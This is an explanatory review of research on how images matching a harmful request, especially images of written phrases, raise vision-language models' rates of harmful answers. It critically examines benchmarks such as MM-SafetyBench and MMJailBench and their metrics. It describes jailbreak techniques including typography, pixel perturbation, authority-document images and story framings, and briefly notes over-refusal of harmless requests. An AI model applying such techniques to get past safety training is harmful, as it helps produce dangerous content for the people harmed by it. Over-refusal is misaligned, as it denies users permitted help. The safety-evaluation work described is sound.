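# Query-relevant images and harmful completions in vision-language models

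## How a vision-language model combines an image with a request

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. If someone sends it a photograph of a bicycle pump and asks "how do I use this?", it explains how to use a bicycle pump, even though the question doesn't name the object. The same question with a photograph of a sewing machine gets a different answer.

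The same ability can lead a model to comply with a harmful request that it would refuse as text alone, if the request comes with an image that matches its subject. The image can be an ordinary picture, so a filter that checks only the image may not flag it. Sometimes the image and the request are each harmless alone but harmful together. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives the example of a person asking how to serve a dish, which is harmless unless the photograph shows spoiled food.

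### From pixels to tokens

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The model's first component, the vision encoder, cuts this grid into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The encoder flattens a patch's pixel values into one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix. It then passes all the patches through layers in which each patch's vector takes in information from the others, so that the vector for a patch showing part of a spoke can reflect the bicycle around it. The encoder used in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), a version of the widely used CLIP, divides images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, producing 24 × 24 = 576 vectors per image.

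A language model cannot yet use these vectors. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of fixed length called an embedding. A second component, the projector, maps the patch vectors into that same space. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector is a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

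The vision encoder $g$ converts the image $X_v$ into an output $Z_v$, and the learned matrix $W$ converts $Z_v$ into a row of image tokens, $H_v$. The language model then receives the image tokens and text tokens in one sequence.

Inside the language model, attention layers do the combining. For each position in the sequence the model computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at every permitted position, and takes an average of the value vectors there, weighted by how well query and key match:

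$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, $d_h$ is the dimension of a key vector, and $M$ blocks attention from each position to later ones. The answer comes after the image and the request, so the model can use every image patch and every word of the request when it generates each word of the answer.

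The language model needs little adjustment to process images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, to an existing vision encoder through a projector with about 50 million parameters. They trained only the projector. The language model processes the projected patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", and its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, was 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. The image tokens start out unlike text tokens, but the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77.

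Newer designs connect images and text in different ways. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model in which a small network merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one token. The model also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. *NeoMME* (2026) lists further designs. Flamingo keeps the image outside the text sequence and adds attention layers that give the language model access to it, while Fuyu and EVE have no separate vision encoder and feed patches directly to the main network.

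### How the answer comes out

Whatever the wiring, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid \text{text}, \text{image}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid \text{text}, \text{image}, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. The image appears in every factor, and so does the request. Any relevant piece of context can therefore change the next word, and a changed word becomes context for all the words after it. If the image makes a helpful opening a little more likely than a refusal, the rest of the answer builds on that opening.

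In the formula, an image can change the answer, but the size and direction of the change aren't specified. Lee and colleagues found changes in both directions in GLM-5.2. Adding the image raised the model's accuracy on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7%, but lowered its score by 14.1 points on a task comparing how reflective two surfaces are.

### Training to answer and training to refuse

Visual instruction tuning trains a language model on images paired with questions and helpful answers, so that it follows instructions about images. For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the training examples from captions and lists of object positions. It produced 158,000 samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of complex reasoning. The first stage of training used 595,000 captioned images and changed only the projector. The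 second stage changed both the projector and the language model. The vision encoder stayed fixed throughout. Only the tokens of the answer counted towards the training error, so the model learned to produce the answer given the image and the instruction. None of the three kinds of sample was designed to teach refusal, and experiments are needed to determine whether such training weakens refusals that a model had learned earlier.

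Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same probabilities. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they score its answers and reward it for declining. Both methods make a refusal more likely after similar requests, but this learned response may not carry over to contexts unlike those in the training. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA on Vicuna, a text-only chat model, so any tendency to refuse that LLaVA inherited from Vicuna was learned from conversations without images.

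In the formula, a refusal is a string of tokens like any other, and in practice there is no sharp line between refusal and compliance. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graded responses on five levels. Level 1 is an open refusal with an explanation, and level 2 is a response that seems to engage but redirects or avoids the request. Level 3 is partial help with heavy caveats, level 4 is substantial help with some reservations, and level 5 is full compliance. They counted levels 3 to 5 as harmful. The labels measure the model's willingness rather than its competence, so instructions that would fail in practice still count as harmful if the model was evidently complying.

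### Three ways an image can contribute to a harmful answer

**Pixel perturbation** means small numerical changes to an image, computed to alter a model's output while people see little or no difference. The usual method works backwards through the model to find how each pixel value affects the output, which requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can also compute the changes on open models other than the target. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines this case. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), however, reports that images optimised against a single model worked on that model but had little or no effect on new ones, even ones that shared its vision encoder or language model.

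**Text in the image** is words drawn or printed in the picture, which the model reads as language; papers call this typography. Developers train models to read such text because users want help with receipts, forms and screenshots. The Qwen Team collected 30 million images to train Qwen3-VL to read text. An image can contain most of a request. In a harmless example, Lee and colleagues turned whole mathematics problems into images for one stage of their training, and the accompanying text only asked the model to solve the problem in the picture. A person can make a request this way without access to the model's weights.

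**A scene that matches the request** can also be made without access to the model's weights. The picture shows the subject of the request and contains no hidden signal or writing. If the request is vague, as with the bicycle pump, the picture identifies the missing object. If the request is already complete in words, the picture adds no instruction, and it is much less obvious why the answer should change.

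A query-relevant image shows the subject of the request as a scene, as written words, or as both. If a model gives harmful answers more often with such images, it could be because it reads a word or because it recognises an object. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of harmful questions with matching images, tests each question separately with a scene, with written words and with both, so the results can be compared.

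### Counting harmful answers

Most studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that a judge rules the model answered harmfully. The word "attack" is a convention, and papers use it even when the image is an unaltered photograph. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function $J$ that takes a response $R$ and the prompt $P$ and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 otherwise. With one response to each of $n$ requests,

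$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The judge may be a person, a program that looks for set phrases, or another model.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. It is measured separately from the rate of harmful responses because a response can be neither harmful nor a refusal. For example, suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests with matching images. Model A recognises every image, while Model B misreads 80 of them and gives irrelevant replies.

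| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 40 | 16 |
| Refusals | 60 | 4 |
| Irrelevant replies | 0 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 16% |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 4% |

Model B looks much safer by attack success rate, but it understood the images in only 20 requests and answered 16 of those harmfully, or 80%. If it understood every image, and that proportion held with nothing else changed, its attack success rate would rise from 16% to 80%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced the refusal rate because they found models that stayed "safe" by misreading the writing in an image or by describing the picture instead of answering the question.

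Even the two rates together do not show what triggers a refusal. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) made controlled changes to the evidence that determines whether a case is dangerous, and checked whether the behaviour of eleven models changed to match. When the change made an unsafe case safe, the models switched correctly in only 30.4% to 58.4% of cases. A model that refuses every request accompanied by an image of a knife would score well on a test made only of harmful requests, but it would also refuse a cook's harmless request. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and measuring it requires a test set that includes them.

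The judge's errors also affect the measured attack success rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges over the same 596 text responses, which people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65%. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate of about 45% according to the human majority, 53% according to the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% according to the three chat models. The chat models were small open models with instructions that Gao had not tuned, so the 3% is probably an extreme case, but the spread is still larger than many of the differences that papers report.

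Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance in many settings. But they labelled only responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, so their evidence is mainly about false alarms and is little help in estimating how much harm judges miss.

Both of those studies used only text. When a request includes an image, the judge must also consider the image, because the same bland list of steps may be harmless with one picture and dangerous with another. The judge's instructions in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) therefore require it to examine the image before reading the response, and to assess the response based on both the image and the request.

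Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from two studies are comparable only if they are valid estimates of comparable quantities. A difference in the number of attempts per request can be enough to make the rates incomparable. If a model answers a given request harmfully 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, a study that tries once will record 5% on average, while one that tries ten times and counts any success will record about 40%.

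## The first benchmark of harmful questions with matching images

MM-SafetyBench grew out of a small comparison on LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA. Liu and colleagues took 300 harmful questions in three scenarios and paired each with either a relevant image from a web search or a random, unrelated image. With the unrelated images, the attack success rate was 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. With the relevant images, the rate was much higher in all three scenarios, though the chart showing this has no printed values.

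Both halves of this comparison include an image, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the difference. Something about the relevant images mattered, and it may have been text rather than the scene, because pictures from a web search often contain captions, labels or signs that the model can read.

Liu and colleagues posted the paper in November 2023 as *Query-Relevant Images Jailbreak Large Multi-Modal Models*. They later renamed it after the benchmark, and it appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

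### Why a relevant image might matter

Liu and colleagues suggested that a relevant image makes a harmful answer more likely because it engages the component that links pictures to language. Developers usually train this component on data without safety examples, so it never learned to refuse anything, even though the language model may have learned to refuse harmful requests in text.

The low rates with unrelated images narrow this hypothesis. Unrelated images pass through the same encoder and projector as relevant ones, so activating the component can't be enough to produce harmful completions. A relevant image would have to do something more, perhaps by making the request look like the ordinary questions about pictures that the model learned to answer during visual instruction tuning. A simpler possibility is that the picture gives the model more information about the subject, which makes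 its answer more specific and therefore more likely to count as harmful.

If the hypothesis is right, adding refusals to the visual training should weaken the effect. Training studies can test this, but MM-SafetyBench can't, because Liu and colleagues ran every model with its released weights.

### The questions and the images

The full benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios taken from a list of uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited or restricted. In eight, an answer can be harmful in itself: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. The other five are political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions.

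Each question is paired with three images: a scene made by an image generator, the question's key phrase shown as text, and a combination of the two. This gives 5,040 image-text pairs.

In the text-only test, the model receives the original question. For the image tests, GPT-4 reworded the question to replace the key phrase with a reference to the image. The published abstract says the method needs no adversarial attack on the text or the images, which is true in the sense that nobody computes a pixel perturbation or an odd string of characters. But the image tests don't simply add a picture to the original question, and this greatly affects what the results can show.

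GPT-4 also served as the judge, with different criteria for different scenarios:

- In the eight plainly harmful scenarios, a response is unsafe if it contains harmful content.
- In the two political scenarios, a response is safe only if the model declines to take part.
- In the legal, financial and health scenarios, the model is supposed to say that it isn't qualified to advise and to warn of the risks.

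The last rule leads to some strange results. For example, one question in the health scenario asks for advice on managing menopause symptoms, and a sensible answer without a disclaimer counts as a successful attack, just as instructions for a crime do.

Three engineers checked GPT-4's verdicts against their own, and Liu and colleagues concluded that its verdicts were as good as manual review. But for the eight plainly harmful scenarios, GPT-4 received only the model's answer, without the question or image, so it could miss answers that are dangerous only in context.

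### Results for LLaVA-1.5

The main results are for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion model. The first column of figures is the average Liu and colleagues report, and the other two are recalculated from their results, with each scenario counting equally.

| Test | All 13 scenarios | 8 plainly harmful scenarios | 5 political and professional scenarios |
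|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.01% | 11.4% | about 88% |
| Scene | 45.37% | 16.1% | about 92% |
| Written phrase | 71.52% | 55.2% | about 98% |
| Scene and written phrase | 72.14% | 55.6% | about 99% |

The overall average overstates the text-only rate for plainly harmful questions, which was about 11%, not 41%. It also understates how much the images raise that rate. With both the scene and the written phrase, the rate rises by 44 points in the eight plainly harmful scenarios, compared with 31 points overall. The overall rise is smaller because the political and professional scenarios start so high that they have little room to rise.

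Liu and colleagues attribute the high starting rates in those five scenarios to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, which may have had too little safety training on these topics. The strict criteria probably also contribute, since a model fails the health scenario if it answers the question like a reference book.

The written phrase accounted for nearly all of the rise in the eight plainly harmful scenarios. It raised the rate from 11.4% to 55.2%, while the scene alone raised it to 16.1%. Adding the scene to the written phrase raised the rate by a negligible 0.4 points. The written phrase raised the rate in all 13 scenarios for both sizes of the model, while the scene raised it in ten scenarios for the smaller model and nine for the larger.

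So for this model, most of the effect that the paper's first title attributed to "query-relevant images" came from images of words. Liu and colleagues note that typography was the more effective of the two, and suggest this is because the written phrase relates directly to the harmful question.

The rate also varied across the eight scenarios. With both the scene and the phrase, it was 77.3% for illegal activity and 47.9% for hate speech, but only 15.6% for economic harm. The economic harm scenario includes topics such as gambling and payday lending, where a general answer can easily be harmless.

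The text-only rate for malware is 26.32%, which is impossible with the benchmark's 44 malware questions, since 11 answers would be 25.00% and 12 would be 27.27%. The text-only rates therefore seem to come from a somewhat different set of questions, or from one with some answers missing. This discrepancy could hardly explain a 44-point jump, but it could matter for the scene's effect, which is under five points.

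### The same images with other models and judges

Liu and colleagues repeated the four tests on MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023. Its attack success rate, averaged over the eight plainly harmful scenarios, was 0.7% with text only, 6.5% with the scene, 17.3% with the written phrase and 17.9% with both. The tests rank in the same order as for LLaVA-1.5, but the rates are much lower and the scene accounts for a larger part of the rise.

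The average over all 13 scenarios is less reliable. The paper reports 41.82% for MiniGPT-4 with the scene, 5.73 points above text alone, and concludes that scenes work better on MiniGPT-4 than on LLaVA-1.5. But the 13 rates in the same table average 36.85%, only 0.76 points above text alone. On plainly harmful questions, the scene raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.8 points. Much of the difference between these two increases comes from political lobbying, where the scene lowered the rate from 98% to 64%. The paper's conclusion may still hold for the plainly harmful questions, but LLaVA-1.5's rate rose by 4.7 points on them, so the difference is slight.

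An independent rerun in *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence. It used a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, and included a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The paper reports the share of safe responses, so the attack success rates below are 100 minus its figures. These averages include the political and professional questions.

| Model | Text only | Scene | Written phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
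| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 54.8% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.2% | 50.5% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

The written phrase again has the larger effect in all three models. The effect of the scene varies more. The scene adds one point for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, between eight and nine for the larger one, and about twelve for Qwen2-VL. A scene can therefore matter more than it did in the original LLaVA-1.5-7B results.

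Hu and colleagues describe their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as not much different from the original ones. The pattern is similar, but their text-only rate is almost 13 points higher than the original 41.01%, a difference larger than any effect of a scene in the table. Comparing tests within one study is therefore safer than comparing results between the two studies.

The rates of harmful completions can shift much further when the questions change as well. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same three ways of making images, but with a different collection of 2,000 harmful questions and a different judge, Llama Guard. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rates were 6.8% with the scene, 6.5% with the written phrase and 20.1% with both. The corresponding rates in MM-SafetyBench were 45%, 72% and 72%.

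Even the order changed for that model. The written phrase had no advantage over the scene, and only the combination stood out. Across all ten models that Luo and colleagues tested, the averages were about 6.5% with the scene, 14.9% with the phrase and 19.5% with both, so the phrase generally had a larger effect than the scene. The questions and the judge both changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. The finding that LLaVA-1.5 answers 72% of harmful questions when they come with a matching image therefore applies only to the questions and rules used in that test.

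### What the design cannot separate

The written-phrase test differs from the text-only test in three ways: the question omits its key phrase, an image accompanies the question, and the image contains the phrase in writing. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain the rise from 11% to 55%.

If safety training had taught the model to refuse when certain words occur in the user's text, moving those words out of the text might be enough to prevent a refusal, as long as the model can still infer the request. Alternatively, reading the words from an image may itself make the model less likely to refuse. It wouldn't matter in either case whether the picture shows a relevant scene.

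The scene-only test has a different problem. Neither the reworded question nor the picture contains the key phrase, so the model has to infer the subject from the scene, and some activities are hard to recognise in a single generated picture. If the model guesses wrong, its answer will probably be harmless, and the judge will count it as safe. The paper's instructions for rewording make this worse, since they produce questions that mention a written phrase in the image. If such a question were paired with a scene alone, it would refer to text that wasn't there.

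For these reasons, the 4.7-point rise with the scene could underestimate the effect of a relevant picture on a request that is already complete in words. It could also overestimate that effect, because some of the rise may come from the rewording. The benchmark doesn't include the original question with the scene or the reworded question with an unrelated image, two tests that would help separate these possibilities.

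The 300-question comparison is more useful on this point than the later benchmark because it directly varied how relevant the image was. But it covered only one model and three scenarios, and the web images could contain writing.

There was a good reason to reword the questions, however. If the text states the harmful subject, a model can refuse without looking at the image, so the test shows little about whether it can interpret the two together. Hu and colleagues found this problem in four other collections of harmful questions with images. They used an automated classifier to judge whether each pair was unsafe, and then whether the text alone was. In every collection, fewer than 1% of pairs were flagged only when the classifier considered the image. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the share was still below 5%.

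Hu and colleagues consider MM-SafetyBench less prone to this problem because the key phrase is in the image. However, this means that the wording changes along with the image. A benchmark can keep the full request in the text and vary only the image, or it can make the model rely on the image to understand the request. These designs test different things. MM-SafetyBench uses the second, but its baseline has the full request in the text, as in the first.

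### Models that only looked safe

The benchmark covered 12 open models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, IDEFICS, InstructBLIP, CogVLM and Qwen-VL. Several had low attack success rates, but Liu and colleagues found that a low rate often had little to do with safety.

Some models misread the image, and others followed instructions poorly. In one example, MiniGPT-4 answered the text-only question safely but only described the image when it was added. IDEFICS seemed unable to interpret the same request and asked for more context. Liu and colleagues attribute a third group of failures to overfitting, in which training made a model too narrow to give a detailed answer. Their example is CogVLM, whose emphasis on avoiding invented details seemed to stop it from using the knowledge in its language model.

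The refusal rates support this reading. None of the models that Liu and colleagues evaluated had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused. IDEFICS had a low attack success rate because its responses were irrelevant.

MiniGPT-4's lower rate on plainly harmful questions (17.9%, against 55.6% for LLaVA-1.5) may reflect worse reading and weaker instruction-following rather than better safety training.

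Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of LLaVA with different language models on a reduced set of questions. The attack success rate was 77.33% for the version with Vicuna-7B and 66.72% for the one with the smaller Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. They took this as evidence that models which follow instructions better are easier to compromise when their safety training is inadequate. Two models are weak evidence for that claim, especially since Vicuna and Phi-2 differ in much more than size. The reduced set is also an imprecise measure. For economic harm, LLaVA with Vicuna-7B scored 58.33% on it, compared with 15.57% on the full set.

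The results therefore describe open models from 2023, and Liu and colleagues cautioned that their method might work less well on closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Newer models often resist it. In *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), commercial models had attack success rates from 0% to about 30% with images of this kind, though *MMJailBench* (2026) still finds increases of up to 13 points from relevant images.

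A low score on MM-SafetyBench is now harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues warned that the method could lose its effect if developers trained new models on data made in the same way. Hu and colleagues observed that most of the questions use the same stock phrasing to refer to the image, so a model could learn to refuse that phrasing without learning much about harmful requests.

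## Experiments that change only the image

MM-SafetyBench reworded each question when it added an image, so its results can't show how much of the rise came from the image itself. Two studies from 2026 tested this by sending the same request every time and changing only the image. One found that relevant images raised the attack success rate by an average of about nine percentage points across four models. The other found a clear effect in only one of five models.

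### Separating relevance from the presence of an image

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 requests without an image, and to 40 of the same 100 requests with matching images. The wording can't explain the difference, because it didn't change. But the model might have reacted to having any image at all, rather than to the match. Sending the same requests with irrelevant images separates these two effects. If $R$ is the attack success rate,

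$$R_{\text{relevant}} - R_{\text{none}} = (R_{\text{irrelevant}} - R_{\text{none}}) + (R_{\text{relevant}} - R_{\text{irrelevant}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of having an image, and the second is the effect of its relevance. If the model gave 38 harmful answers with irrelevant images, eight of the ten extra answers would come from having an image and two from its relevance.

Adding an image, even a blank one, can greatly change how often models refuse requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared refusals of harmless requests with no image and with a blank canvas. The blank canvas made no difference for neutral requests, but with it models refused many more requests that only sound dangerous, though the size of the increase varied between models. If the same happens with harmful requests, comparing relevant images with no image would underestimate the effect of relevance.

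Ideally, the irrelevant images would resemble the relevant ones in everything except how well they match the request. A relevant picture for a harmful request often shows something menacing, and it may come from an image generator or contain text. A photograph of a forest differs from such a picture in all these ways as well as in its subject.

### Five kinds of relevant image

*MMJailBench* starts from 272 harmful aims in nine areas, including cyber abuse, economic harm and violence. It combines each aim with six framings, such as an academic analysis or a story, and with five kinds of relevant image. It also varies the "carrier" by either typing the instruction or writing it in an image. This gives 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 tests per model, or 261,120 responses from 16 models.

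GPT-5 scored every response from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the response scored 4 or 5, meaning it gave actionable help. In a check against human experts, the attack success rate was 0.3 points higher with GPT-5's scores than with the experts'.

The five kinds of image show a danger related to the aim, a work scene, a person in a relevant profession, an identity credential or a document authorizing the activity. A separate comparison added four controls: no image, a blank image, random noise and a picture of nature. The last column below is the difference from the nature image, calculated from the paper's figures.

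| Image | Attack success rate | Change from no image | Change from nature image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization document | 47.73% | +12.96 | +12.24 |
| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 | +9.75 |
| Work scene | 44.87% | +10.10 | +9.38 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 | +8.11 |
| Danger | 43.22% | +8.45 | +7.73 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 | +1.47 |
| Noise | 35.53% | +0.76 | +0.04 |
| Nature | 35.49% | +0.72 | 0 |
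| No image | 34.77% | 0 | −0.72 |

The five relevant images average 44.9%, which is 10.2 points above no image. The nature image accounts for 0.7 of those points, leaving 9.4 for relevance. With the blank image as the control instead, relevance accounts for 8.0 points. So in this test, most of the rise came from what the image showed rather than from the presence of an image.

The nature image is probably the best baseline of the four. Each rate combines 3,264 responses per model (272 aims × 6 framings × 2 carriers), so the "no image" condition seems to include requests written in an image. If it does, half of the requests in that condition weren't image-free. This doesn't affect the comparison between nature images and relevant ones.

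The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. If all the responses were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two rows would be about 1.2 points. The effects of noise and nature images are smaller than that, while the effect of every relevant image is several times larger.

### Which models the comparison covers

The table covers only four of the 16 models: Step3-VL-10B, Gemma 3 12B, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper doesn't state this beside the table, but the five averages for relevant images match the means of these four models to two decimal places, and the paper's discussion of the controls names the same four.

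For the other 12 models, the paper reports how the rates differ between five kinds of relevant image, but not what happens without a relevant image. It describes the effect of image content as "consistently positive across models", but it measures that effect as the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates across the five kinds, which can't be negative. The gaps range from 0.8 points for GPT-5 to 11.3 for GLM-4.6V. They show how much the choice of relevant image matters, but not whether relevance raises the rate.

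The effect also differed among the four models. Step3-VL-10B and Doubao had larger gaps between relevant images and controls than Gemma did. Claude had a relatively high rate without any image, and its rate with relevant images averaged only 8.9%. If relevance had no effect on Claude, the overall rise of 10.2 points would imply an average rise of about 13.5 points in the other three models. The average could therefore combine a substantial effect in some models with almost none in others.

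### Images that suggest permission

Authorization documents produced the highest rate in the four-model comparison, 4.5 points above danger scenes. *MMJailBench* suggests that these documents make a request seem legitimate and so weaken refusals. This is plausible, and *GradeTrap* (2026) reports that authority cues in images shift models' judgments in other tasks, even when the models are told to ignore them.

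But across all 16 models, authorization documents have a smaller advantage, at only about 1.4 points above danger scenes. Averaging the paper's results for each model gives 46.7% for authorization documents, 46.1% for work scenes, 46.0% for identity credentials, 45.3% for danger scenes and 44.0% for professional roles.

Authorization documents had the highest rate in eight of the 16 models, including all four in the comparison with controls. For Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B, documents had the lowest rate of the five kinds. The four-model table therefore makes authority cues look more important than they were across all 16 models.

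An authorization document matches the subject of a request, but it also claims that someone has approved the activity, which a person could simply type. The credentials and documents also contain writing, so the model may be responding to the words. To separate these possibilities, the benchmark would need a typed version of the same claim, or a document that authorizes a different activity. Danger and work scenes, which are closer to a simple match in subject, raised the rate by 7.7 and 9.4 points over nature images.

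### Framing, carrier and choice of model

The wording around a request affected the attack success rate much more than the image did. Across the 16 models, the rate averaged 64% when the request took the form of a story and 23% when it assigned the model a system role. The gap could be much larger within a single model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate ranged from 0.7% to 91.4% across the six framings, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% across the five kinds of image.

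None of the six framings is the plain request; all present the harmful aim in a way that might make a model more willing to answer. This helps explain why the rate was already 34.77% without a relevant image. The nine-point effect of relevance therefore applies to requests that already had persuasive framing. It could be smaller for a plain request that a model refuses almost every time, because there would be few borderline cases in which an image could change the outcome.

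Instructions written in images succeeded 40.59% of the time, compared with 50.70% for typed ones. Models misunderstood 4.14% of the instructions in images and 0.37% of the typed ones. Without those cases, the rates are 42.34% and 50.89%, so misunderstanding explains only about 1.6 points of the ten-point gap.

This seems to conflict with MM-SafetyBench, where moving a key phrase into the image greatly increased harmful answers. But MM-SafetyBench also changed the wording, while *MMJailBench* compared the same framed instruction typed and written in the image, with a relevant image in both cases. *MMJailBench* also tested newer models, and the gap between the two versions ranged from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. These results don't support a general rule that writing an instruction in an image is more or less dangerous than typing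 it.

The largest differences were between models, with average rates ranging from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge and could have favoured its own answers, but its close agreement with the human experts makes a large bias unlikely. GPT-5's rate is so low that almost no effect of relevance could be detected in either direction.

### When to attribute a difference to one property

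In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested five main models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They kept the harmful instruction the same and varied the images from several published attacks. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were harmful.

Chen and colleagues first tested the plain requests on five models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% to 8.6% without an image, from 0% to 10.9% with a harmless, unrelated photograph, and from 28% to 84% with one type of attack image. These attack images combine writing related to the harmful request with other pictures, so the increase doesn't show that relevance matters. Chen and colleagues then tested relevance by keeping the writing and layout fixed and changing only the surrounding pictures.

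Before testing the models, the researchers measured properties of each image, including its variation in pixel values, compressed file size and number of panels. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how similar each image was to the request. They also recorded whether the surrounding pictures were photographs, generated scenes or noise.

They attribute a difference in the success rate to a property only if no other measured property changed. If several changed, they call the result "jointly attributed" and don't try to estimate how much each contributed.

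Gemma-3-4B's results show why it is useful to compare relevant and unrelated images from the same source. Its success rate was 41% with unrelated photographs and 66% with relevant scenes made by an image generator. The generated scenes also differed from the photographs in pixel variety and file size, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to relevance alone. When Chen and colleagues used generated scenes that didn't match the request, the rate was still 60%, which preserved 19 of the 25 points.

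An audit using the same rule also overturned an apparent finding that the success rate rises steeply with the number of panels in a composite. Only the largest version had included the panels with the harmful writing. In a corrected test that kept the writing visible and varied the number of distinct surrounding pictures, neither Gemma-3-4B nor Qwen3-VL-8B showed a significant effect.

However, the rule can't account for unmeasured properties, and Chen and colleagues chose it after collecting the data. It also excludes a property as an alternative explanation if the property moves in the opposite direction to the success rate. This is a mistake if less visual detail makes harmful answers more likely, which seems possible because blurring the unrelated photographs raised Gemma-3-4B's rate from 41% to 55%. The main test of relevance holds the measured properties nearly constant, so it doesn't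 depend on this part of the rule.

### Reassigning the same scenes to different requests

The main test is a reassignment control. An image generator makes scenes for every request, and each request appears with its own scenes in the relevant condition and with those made for another request in the reassigned condition. To take a harmless example, a reassigned question about baking might appear with a bicycle workshop, one about bicycles with a campsite, and one about camping with a bakery.

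If $Y(q_i, s_j)$ is 1 when the model answers request $i$ harmfully with the scenes made for request $j$, and 0 otherwise, the effect of removing relevance is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y(q_i, s_{\pi(i)}) - Y(q_i, s_i)\right], \qquad \pi(i) \neq i$$

Here $\pi$ is a fixed reshuffling that never gives a request its own scenes. Both conditions use the same requests and the same set of scenes, so only the pairing changes, and neither condition can have brighter, stranger or more menacing pictures overall. Average pixel variety was the same to two decimal places and average file size differed by 0.1 kilobytes, while the average CLIP similarity between image and request fell from 0.254 to 0.196 after reshuffling.

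The table shows the results with one answer per request.

| Model | Relevant scenes | Reassigned scenes | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | −2 (−7 to 3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 26% | +4 (−2 to 9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 17% | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66% | 60% | −6 (−12 to 0) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84% | 81% | −3 (−8 to 2) |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B had a significant change. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on this model with three answers per request and found that removing relevance lowered the success rate by 11.9 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.0), from 23% to about 11%.

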